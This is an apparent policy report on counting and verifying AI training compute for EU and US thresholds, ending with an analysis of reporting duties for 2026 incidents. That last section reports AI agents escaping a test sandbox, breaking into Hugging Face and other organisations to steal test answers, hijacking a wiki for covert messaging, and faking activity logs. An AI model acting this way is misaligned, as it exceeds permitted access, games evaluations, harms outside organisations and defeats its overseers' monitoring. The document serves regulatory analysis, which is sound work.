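One of the European Commission's examples shows the risk of guessing utilisation. In its guidelines, the Commission estimates that an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 hours on H100 chips and an assumed utilisation of 50%. At 20% and 60% utilisation, the ends of the usual range, the same hours would give 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

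The parameter-based formula suggests that even the lowest of these figures could be too high. To reach 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the highest token count the guidelines give for any other language model in their examples. Even 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP would have required 44 trillion. The chips may have run very inefficiently, or spent much of their time on other work, such as running a second model. An official who received only the hardware-based estimate would have no reason to ask about either possibility.

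Outsiders' guesses about secret models can be further off. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's statement about models below 10^26 FLOP, which also covers training after the initial stage. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series. That guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each parameter. After the statement, Nesov thought 450 billion and 60 were more plausible:

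- before: 6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP
- after: 6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The total fell by a factor of about four, although neither input changed by more than a factor of about two. An error in the number of parameters affects the total twice, because the assumed amount of data depends on the number of parameters. The new figure is also a guess, since Anthropic did not specify which models were below 10^26.

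### Which computations count?

A developer with perfect records still has to decide which compute to count. According to the AI Act's preamble, the total covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

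Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test. Developers would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would exclude computation that could be used equally well to train another model. This test differs from the Commission's approach in several places, and the study presents its authors' opinions, not the Commission's position.

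| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Count it, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible | Leave it out if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating a model's attempts in reinforcement learning | Count it, under the general rule | Count it |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Leave it out | Leave it out |
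| Running the teacher to train a student | No specific rule, but the general rule suggests counting it | Count it if the output is specific to the student's training |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | Leave it out | Usually leave it out |
| Merging trained models | Count the training of the combined parameters | Count any shared base once and add the separate training |
| Starting from existing models' parameters | Count the training of those parameters | Count only the model with the most compute |
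| Failed experiments and discarded runs | Leave them out | Leave them out |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Count every operation equally | Count every operation equally, with a possible exception for 1-bit models |
| Minor techniques | No general exemption | No detailed tracking if they total less than 20% of compute |

The wording of the three American state laws makes it less clear whether synthetic data counts towards the 10^26 threshold.

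### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is material that a model generates for use in training. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate it, even for samples that the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used for all 100. Failed experiments with synthetic data do not count if the developer discards the results and only learns from them.

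Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable data toward a model's training compute, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble mentions it. They argue that auditors would struggle to identify synthetic text in a dataset or the model that wrote it. They also want to avoid treating a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it.

According to Epoch AI, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pre-training compute budget, though phi-4 is an extreme case.

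The Commission's rule probably fits the threshold's purpose better, since good synthetic data can make a model more capable. Its exemption for public data is practical, because a developer that collects text from the internet may not know which pages are AI-generated. But two identical models could have different official compute totals if one developer published its synthetic data and the other kept it private.

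### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model attempts problems, and the training software rewards good answers. The usual formula for training compute does not work well for this training, because it leaves out the compute used to generate the attempts.

*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) breaks down the compute used per update in several post-training methods. Each update needs a forward pass through the model being trained, a forward pass through a second model for comparison, and one backward pass. If the models are the same size, this takes 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 operations per parameter for each token. Generating the attempt adds about 2 more, bringing the total to 10. A developer that used the usual figure of 6 operations would therefore underreport compute for this stage by 40%, and by more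 if it also left out attempts that it generated but did not train on. Compute also depends strongly on the length of the attempts, which can change during training.

In other systems, generating the attempts takes nearly all the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searched through possible future positions before each move. Erben and colleagues calculate that this search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the move took about 10^11. Counting only the training passes would miss more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would include the search because it depended on the program's current state, and it would also count under the Commission's general rule.

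These details mattered less when developers used little compute for the later stages of training. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on later training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total for frontier models.

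Distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a "teacher", can achieve similar results with much less computation. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites a technical report on the Chinese model family Qwen3, in which distillation took 1,800 chip-hours and reinforcement learning took 17,920. The distilled model scored 74.4% on a mathematics competition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, gives a saving of 10 to 100 times for a related method in which a model acts as its own teacher.

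Distillation saves compute for a developer that already has a teacher model, but the European Commission and Erben and colleagues both leave out the compute used to train the teacher. If a developer spent 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a teacher and 5 × 10^24 on training a student, the student could stay below the EU threshold even though much of its ability came from a model well above it. But adding the teacher's full compute to every student would count the same training run ten times if the teacher had ten students.

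### Combined models and low-precision arithmetic

The two approaches differ most on models built from other models. Erben and colleagues give the example of a developer combining ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. They would count only the largest component, so the total would be 10^25 FLOP plus any training after the combination. The Commission's rule includes the compute used to train existing parameters, which would bring the total to 10^26 FLOP, a tenfold difference that is far larger than any error in the Llama calculation.

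Erben and colleagues chose the largest component because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, though they had seen no evidence of this.

Both approaches count low-precision operations the same as high-precision ones. Erben and colleagues justify this by noting that models trained with the same number of operations in 16-bit and 32-bit formats perform almost equally well. Under this rule, a developer that switches to a faster, lower-precision format may report more FLOP for the same number of chip-hours.

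Training compute is harder to measure for models that store each parameter in about one bit. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for large models of this kind, which would cut the reported total by a factor of about 38. But they get 0.16 by comparing how much energy the operations use, which is a poor guide to how many operations there are. The discount also seems to conflict with their own advice to count all operations equally.

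### One invented model on both sides of the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens. To produce some of those tokens, the developer used its own 200-billion-parameter model to generate 6 trillion tokens and kept a quarter of them. It published none of them. Generating each token takes only a forward pass, which is about 2 operations per parameter. The developer then used reinforcement learning on attempts totalling 1 trillion tokens, at 10 operations per parameter for each token. It also trained a reward model to score the attempts, and abandoned an earlier training run.

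| Computation | FLOP | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training: 6 × 100 billion × 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning: 10 × 100 billion × 1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data: 2 × 200 billion × 6 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | Counts | Does not count |
| Training the reward model | 0.5 × 10^24 | Does not count | Does not count |
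| Abandoned run | 3.0 × 10^24 | Does not count | Does not count |
| **Total** | **14.1 × 10^24** | **10.6 × 10^24** | **8.2 × 10^24** |

The total is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rules, so the developer has to notify. Under Erben and colleagues' rules, the model is 18% below the threshold. Their exemption for minor techniques could also exclude reinforcement learning, which is only about 12% of their total, and so reduce the figure to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Logs covering all the chips would show 1.41 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice that figure.

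Small changes in the facts could also alter the outcome. If the developer wrongly counted only the synthetic tokens it kept, its total under the Commission's rules would fall to 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If it had published all 6 trillion synthetic tokens, the correct total would be 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the model would be the same.

Epoch AI's published estimates leave out synthetic data, so its figure for this model would probably be close to 8.2 × 10^24. An official who compared that with a notified figure of 1.1 × 10^25 might suspect an error, even though each number is correct under its own definition.

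### When another company modifies a model

Companies often train an existing model further for their own purposes. The European Commission generally treats such a company as the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The limit is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit at first.

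If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed limit applies. For a model that the AI Act classes as having systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, because the Commission generally uses 10^23 FLOP to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore create duties for a company that modifies its model. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and another company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it. If the company knows the original figure, its limit is 10^25 FLOP and it does not become a provider. If it cannot find out or estimate the figure, its limit is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission.

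The one-third rule also seems to leave a gap just above the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model using 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company trains it further using 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the second company does not become a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The original developer did not do the extra training, so apparently neither company has to notify the Commission. If the original developer had done the extra training itself, the Commission would have treated it as part of the same model's development, and the developer would have had to notify.

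## Can a state body check the compute that developers report?

With the records available today, the AI Office could probably catch gross errors in a compute figure that a developer reports. To look for companies that trained a large model and reported nothing, it could probably draw up a fairly short list of those able to pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It could not confirm a figure close to that threshold or prove that nobody had hidden a training run.

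Erben and colleagues discuss both tasks. They present a range of possible checks and do not recommend a particular scheme.

### When does a developer know that its model will pass the threshold?

Because the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can start before training does, an official who suspects a late report has to work out when the developer knew. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which it becomes more certain:

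1. Infrastructure planning, 3 to 12 months before training: the developer knows how much compute it could use, but little about the model.
2. Architectural design, 1 to 3 months before: it has a rough parameter count and amount of data.
3. Scaling experiments, 2 to 6 weeks before: small trial runs improve the estimate.
4. Resource commitment, at most two weeks before: the developer has fixed the configuration and set aside the chips.
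5. The start of training: engineers can measure actual use.
6. The end of training, typically 2 to 6 months later: the developer knows the total.

Erben and colleagues favour notification at the fourth point, when the estimate is good but the developer has not yet used most of the compute. By then the developer should be able to supply its cluster specification, expected utilisation, estimation method, and the shortest and longest training times it has planned for. An official could compare the estimate with the final total and ask about any large difference.

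The scheme works less well for a developer that trains a model continuously, with no clear start or end. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer notify the Commission when it commits to a training regime that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

### The available checks

| Check | Record needed | Who holds it | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
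| Comparing two estimates | Chip-hours and utilisation; parameters and tokens | Developer | Large mistakes in a declared figure | One company supplies all the inputs |
| Cloud usage | Billing and performance data | Cloud provider | Under-reporting on rented chips | Gives only an upper limit |
| Customer checks | Identity and owners of large customers | Cloud provider | An unknown company renting many chips | Misses companies that own their chips |
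| Chip sales | Large purchases and transfers | Chip makers and sellers | The owner of an undeclared cluster | Shows ownership, not use |
| Power and images | Electricity use; satellite and infrared images | Utilities and satellite operators | An undeclared data centre | Cannot separate training from other work |
| Site audits | Logs of what the chips ran | Data-centre operator | Both under-reporting and hidden runs | Needs access and nearly complete logs |
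| Whistleblowers | Inside knowledge | Employees | Deliberate concealment | Somebody must know and come forward |

### Testing a declared figure

The easiest check is to ask the developer for both the chip-based and the parameter-based estimate. The AI Office can request the inputs even though the Commission's guidelines require only one method. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, so a smaller gap is weak evidence.

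If a model used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, its developer could assume too low a utilisation and calculate only 9 × 10^24 from the chips, while the parameter-based formula gives 1.7 × 10^25. The two results are within the usual factor of two but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An official with both figures would know to ask about utilisation, while one with only the chip-based figure would see nothing wrong. Comparing the figures might not reveal deliberate cheating, because a developer could adjust both.

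Electricity use offers a third estimate, because an official can work out from the energy consumed roughly how many hours the chips ran. The AI Act already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. But that number also comes from the developer, so it is more useful for catching mistakes than for catching fraud.

Officials could also estimate a model's training compute from its performance. Scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add parameters, data and compute, give a rough idea of how much pre-training a given score should need. If a developer reported 5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that performed like others above 10^26, officials would have reason to check the figure. The figure could still be accurate, because better algorithms or distillation from a larger model could produce the same result. This method is useful for choosing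 which models to check, but it can't settle whether a figure is wrong.

Cloud providers' records are better evidence because they do not come from the developer. Providers already track what their customers use, for billing and performance monitoring. If a customer had tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network for several weeks, it was probably training a large model. The chips' speed, the rental time and an assumed utilisation then give a ceiling on the compute. The training run could have used much less, since the customer may have used some of the time for experiments.

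A developer could avoid this check by dividing its work. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the largest models, describes a company that trains half of a model on one cloud order and the rest on another. To identify such runs, Heim and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that providers share information in a form that protects customers' privacy. It also suggests that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would keep most customers' data private, but the number of reports would then depend on how readily each provider suspected a violation. The check is also weaker when the cloud provider and the developer belong to the same company.

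### Looking for a run that nobody declared

An official looking for an undeclared run first needs to know who has enough chips. Cloud providers could record the identity, owners and purpose of every customer that uses more than a certain amount of compute, much as banks identify customers to prevent money laundering. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, called for a basic version of this for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

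Companies with their own chips would not appear in those records. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a proposal that chip makers and sellers report transfers of AI chips, which would help officials trace who owns them. Some owners announce their purchases anyway. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours. The announcement shows that Meta could train a model above the threshold, but not how many it trained.

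Satellite images, infrared sensors and electricity records could reveal a large undeclared data centre, but they don't show whether the machines inside are training a model, answering users' questions or doing something unrelated to AI. Erben and colleagues consider such monitoring intrusive and would keep it as a last resort against companies suspected of persistent fraud.

### The most that a cluster could compute

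A cluster's size limits what its owner could have trained. This limit is the chip-based estimate with utilisation set to 100%.

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers. In 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds, a cluster of exactly that size could perform at most:

10^20 FLOP/s × 7.8 million seconds = 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP

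At a more realistic utilisation of 40%, the cluster would perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations. So a cluster just below the order's limit could have trained a model well above every compute threshold now in force without anyone having to report the cluster.

The same calculation can show which clusters are too small to reach a threshold. To reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, a cluster needs at least 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1,300 H100s at peak speed in the 16-bit format. For the American threshold of 10^26, it needs 13,000. An official could safely ignore a smaller cluster if it worked alone, in that format, for no more than 90 days. In the faster 8-bit format, the limits fall to 650 and 6,500. An official would have to assume the fastest format the chips support and add together any clusters that might have worked on the same model.

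### Audits and whistleblowers

For a cluster above these limits, officials need to know what the chips did. *International Agreements on AI Safety* mentions both routine inspections and challenge inspections, which an authority carries out when it suspects something. *Certified Safe* considers undeclared training a "shallow" challenge, partly because few data centres are capable of it and partly because their owners already had to report them. But that duty came from Executive Order 14110 and ended when the order was revoked.

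*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", which an auditor could use to check a developer's report. The developer proves what each job on its chips was and shows that the jobs add up to the data centre's full capacity, leaving no room for a hidden run. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) similarly proposes ruling out a forbidden run partly by proving which other runs took place.

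This requires very complete records. In the 90-day example, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation would need only about 3% of the cluster's chip-hours, so an auditor who could account for 95% of them could not rule it out. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32%, so the same auditor could easily rule it out. Compute accounting is therefore much more practical at the American threshold than at the European one, at least for the biggest clusters.

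The auditor also needs to know that the declared jobs are genuine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes re-running part of a job in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that the job took place. It also describes dividing the chips into small groups, with connections between groups too slow for them to train a large model together. The auditor would then not have to check every job.

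*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that future chips produce signed measurements of the computation in a training run, which would be harder to falsify than a spreadsheet. Shavit's system would combine logs on the chips, regular inspections and tracking through the supply chain. Erben and colleagues think such a system could be highly effective against under-reporting and hidden runs. But the technology was not ready when they wrote in 2025, and the system would need cooperation from governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers around the world.

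Until then, employees may be the best source on deliberate concealment. An engineer who worked on an undeclared run would know about it however many cloud providers the company had used. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act, but it may not protect an engineer who works outside the EU. Whistleblowers are also unlikely to reveal honest mistakes, because employees may not have noticed them.

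### What happened when governments asked data centres about energy

Governments already collect reports from data centres on their energy use, and a statistical office could try to link these reports to compute. The response from data centres has been poor so far.

In the EU, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must file a separate return on each site's energy and water use every year. About 770 facilities, roughly 36% of those eligible, reported in the first round in 2024, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The Green Web Foundation, which tracks the sustainability of internet services, knew of no consequences for operators that did not report. Governments also contributed to the gaps. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* describes criticism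 of how Ireland collated its returns.

The 36% is uncertain because the number of eligible data centres is an estimate. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) drew on sources such as an industry directory for its baseline figures, and the directory's listings come mainly from the operators. A data centre that stayed out of the directory and did not file a return could be missing from both the number that reported and the estimated total.

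The returns also contain little about chips. According to the industry association EUDCA, operators have to report the capacity of IT equipment only if it was installed after 6 June 2024, so a cluster installed in 2023 could be left out. EUDCA also objects that operators who rent space to customers with their own machines have no access to data about that equipment. The law firm DLA Piper considers confidentiality and commercial sensitivity the most notable problems with the reporting requirements.

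The Commission now plans to use the returns for a mandatory sustainability rating and published a revised draft of it in July 2026, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*. A rating might persuade more operators to report, but it would also give them a reason to make their figures look good.

American officials have had similar trouble. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) approached 50 data centres for a pilot study it published in 2021 and got nine usable responses, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concludes that reliable statistics would require both a high-quality list of data centres and the industry's cooperation. In 2026, Texas asked data-centre companies about their water and electricity use, and fewer than a third responded, according to Martinez's *Most data centers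 ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (2026). The 28 companies that responded represented 92 facilities, some still under development.

In 2024 the EIA began a mandatory emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners, who faced penalties of up to $12,937 per violation if they did not answer. A trade association and a Bitcoin mining company sued. They objected to the penalties, the cost of complying and the disclosure of proprietary information, and argued that the government had misused its emergency procedure. A federal court temporarily blocked the survey, and the EIA then agreed to end it and destroy the data it had collected.

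The EIA has since been more cautious. It started voluntary pilots in March 2026, after identifying 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. On 27 November it proposed an annual survey of all American data centres with at least 1 megawatt of IT capacity, and it expects 1,400 respondents. The notice does not specify whether they must answer, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). In April, the EIA's administrator had written to Senator Elizabeth Warren that the office planned a mandatory survey.

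### Could an energy return reveal a training run?

The EIA's proposed 1-megawatt limit suits the EU's compute threshold fairly well. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1 megawatt could power at most about 1,400 of them. At peak speed in the 16-bit format, they could perform 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A complete survey would therefore include nearly every American site that could pass the European threshold by itself in that time, as long as its chips were no more efficient than H100s. As chips improve, officials would have to keep lowering the megawatt limit to cover the same amount of compute. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt rose at least 100-fold between 2008 and 2023.

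A statistician could use such a survey to estimate how much AI computation American data centres could perform, or how many sites are large enough to train a frontier model. An annual electricity total would not show whether a site had trained a model, or which one. The EIA would also collect the data under a confidentiality law and publish only aggregates, so it could not tell a regulator which company had filed an implausible return.

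A register that grid operators use might be easier for a regulator to obtain. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, proposed a registry of large electricity users in July, according to Aton's *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a requirement for utilities to report customers that use 50 megawatts or more, according to a Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). That threshold is rather high for this purpose, because the 13,000 H100s that could reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need only about 9 megawatts for the chips alone.

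### Methane from oil and gas

Researchers have used measurements to test the American government's calculated figures for methane emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates emissions from the oil and gas industry largely by multiplying the number of wells, valves and other equipment by average leak rates. It also uses companies' own reports, many of which rely on similar calculations.

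Alvarez and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, used measurements from individual facilities and checked the results against aircraft readings. They estimated that the industry emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60% more than the EPA's inventory showed. They thought the official methods probably missed gas that escaped when equipment wasn't working normally. Companies could therefore have followed the rules honestly and still reported too little.

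Later measurements showed an even larger gap in some places. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) covered six regions and found that about 3% of the gas produced there escaped, roughly three times the rate in the government's inventory. The share ranged from under 1% in one region to almost 10% in another, so officials could not have corrected every company's report with a single multiplier.

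In 2022 Congress told the EPA to base companies' reports on empirical data. The agency's 2024 rule allowed more use of measurements and required companies to report very large releases that the old formulas had missed. In September 2025, under a new administration, the EPA proposed suspending the oil and gas industry's reports until 2034.

Compute calculations could have a similar weakness, since a formula based on a planned training run omits any work that departed from the plan. But compute would be harder to measure from outside. Researchers can detect methane by flying over a gas field without the owner's help, but they can't tell from a data centre's heat and electricity use how much of its work was training. An independent measurement of compute would almost certainly need records from the chips or the cloud provider.

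### Secrecy, cost and hardware abroad

Developers may object that these records would expose their trade secrets. An official could start with the less sensitive chip-hours and ask for the rest only if the figure looked wrong. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) raises a broader concern that some tools for verifying compute could also allow far-reaching monitoring and control of AI chips. It suggests limiting this power by having the chips' owners provide data voluntarily, without giving the regulator remote access. That would make abuse less likely, but an owner could more easily hide a run by withholding data about it.

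Cost is a weaker objection to simple returns. The EIA expects its survey to take about 8.7 hours per response, or roughly $830 at its hourly rate. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Asking a developer for two estimates and its cloud bills should cost very little by comparison, though questions about individual training runs would take longer to answer and full compute accounting could be much more expensive.

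Hardware in other countries is the hardest problem for the EU. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and the AI Office may have no power to demand records from the cloud companies that operate them. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud providers for usage records and submit them as proof of compliance. This could work for a developer that sells its models in Europe and wants to stay on good terms with the AI Office, but it would do little to expose a company that trained a large model abroad without reporting it.

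## Do AI developers notice incidents and report them?

Regulators depend heavily on AI developers to notice and report incidents, because the only evidence may be in the developer's own logs. By contrast, officials who suspect an undeclared training run can look for chips and electricity use. In 2026, AI agents broke into several outside organisations' systems without being told to, and these cases were the first real test of the new reporting duties.

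### Five cases from 2026

The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. Agents running on those models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report dates the breach to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible.

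That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records for similar cases. One of its managers, Kyla Guru, told California legislators on 10 August that the company had reviewed 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. Someone had left a test environment connected to the internet by mistake, and the models apparently treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Her testimony is in CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Anthropic had published its findings on 30 July, according to a background paper for the same hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

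OpenAI agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. They wrote about 18,000 posts, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) dates the incident to May. It became public on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

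*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two more cases. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it.

| Incident | Who discovered it | When an authority knew | When the public knew | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the breach; OpenAI traced it to its own models | By 21 July, within 10 days of the first compromise | After 5 days for the breach, 10 days for OpenAI's role | California: no, according to state officials. EU: unclear, but OpenAI reported it |
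| OpenAI agents and the German wiki | Outside researchers | Date undisclosed; the Commission had a report by 7 September | More than three months after May | California: no. EU: unclear, but OpenAI reported it |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | OpenAI | A month after OpenAI discovered it | By 23 September | Apparently not in California; unclear in the EU |
| Gemini in an outside laboratory's test | Not known | Not known | After nearly two months | Apparently not in California; unclear in the EU |
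| Claude models and three organisations | Anthropic, in a review of old logs | By 30 July | Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review | California: no. EU: unclear |

The table's intervals for Hugging Face start with the breach, but the month in the Medicare case starts when OpenAI discovered the breach, which may have been well after it happened. It would therefore be unfair to rank the developers by speed using these figures.

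### Did California's law cover the Hugging Face breach?

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the breach with the four categories in that law's definition of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois define the term the same way, so the result would probably have been the same under their laws.

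Two categories, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model, apply only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody.

The catastrophic risk category fits the event better because it includes cyberattacks conducted without meaningful human oversight. However, it requires mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and the known harm to Hugging Face was far smaller.

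The remaining category, deception, is the only one that does not require harm. It would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the breach might count as deception, since the agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But the agents might just have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide their actions.

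On 26 August, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to a summary by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case for deception, although an agent might fake a log to pass a test rather than to evade its developer's monitoring.

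People also disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, which seems closer to the wording. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking skills and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

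The condition about catastrophic risk is probably the hardest to meet. The agents showed considerable skill at hacking, but most improvements in a model's abilities make a disaster slightly more feasible. Arnold and Llerena thought an incident with no injuries and limited financial harm was far from the mass casualties or damage the statute describes.

State officials agreed that the breach was not reportable. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before the outside investigators published their findings, and it is unclear from the quoted remark which condition he thought the breach had failed to meet. Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has nevertheless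 announced an investigation into the breach.

The background paper for legislators describes the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Both the paper and KQED's summary of the law leave out deception, the only category that does not require harm. If legislative staff and journalists can overlook it, some engineers at AI companies may too.

Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only if an incident shows an increased risk of catastrophe, which a developer often can't tell until somebody has investigated it. Two developers with identical incidents could therefore reach different conclusions in good faith, and only one of the incidents would appear in California's figures.

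SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send Cal OES their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The state might learn about a dangerous unreleased model from these assessments, but they would not add to the count of incidents.

Anthropic's three cases would have fallen outside SB 53 for a simpler reason if the Claude models involved were below the law's compute threshold.

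### The European definition

Fischer and Presta think the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the Hugging Face breach either. Nobody died or was injured, and the agents did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The last point is perhaps the most debatable. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Whether that is serious harm to property depends on whether the term covers stolen data and cleanup costs.

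The European Commission reads the definition more broadly and includes cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta point out that its guidance is not binding, but OpenAI signed the whole Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If that period started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, it ended on 25 July. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but Fischer and Presta don't give the date, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the deadline.

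Article 55 applies only once a developer has placed a model on the market, as TNW explains. The model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Read strictly, the article would not have required OpenAI to report what the prototype did, even though it was the more capable of the two models.

This argument is weaker for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because GPT-5.6 was already available to customers. Agents running on it also got into a Hugging Face production machine and took rows from a private dataset. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards for the test, so a lawyer could argue that this version had never been on the market. But it would be odd if a developer could avoid the duty to report by reducing a released model's safeguards.

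The wiki case is even less clear. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, but OpenAI submitted an incident report to the Commission. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". According to TNW, neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to fulfil.

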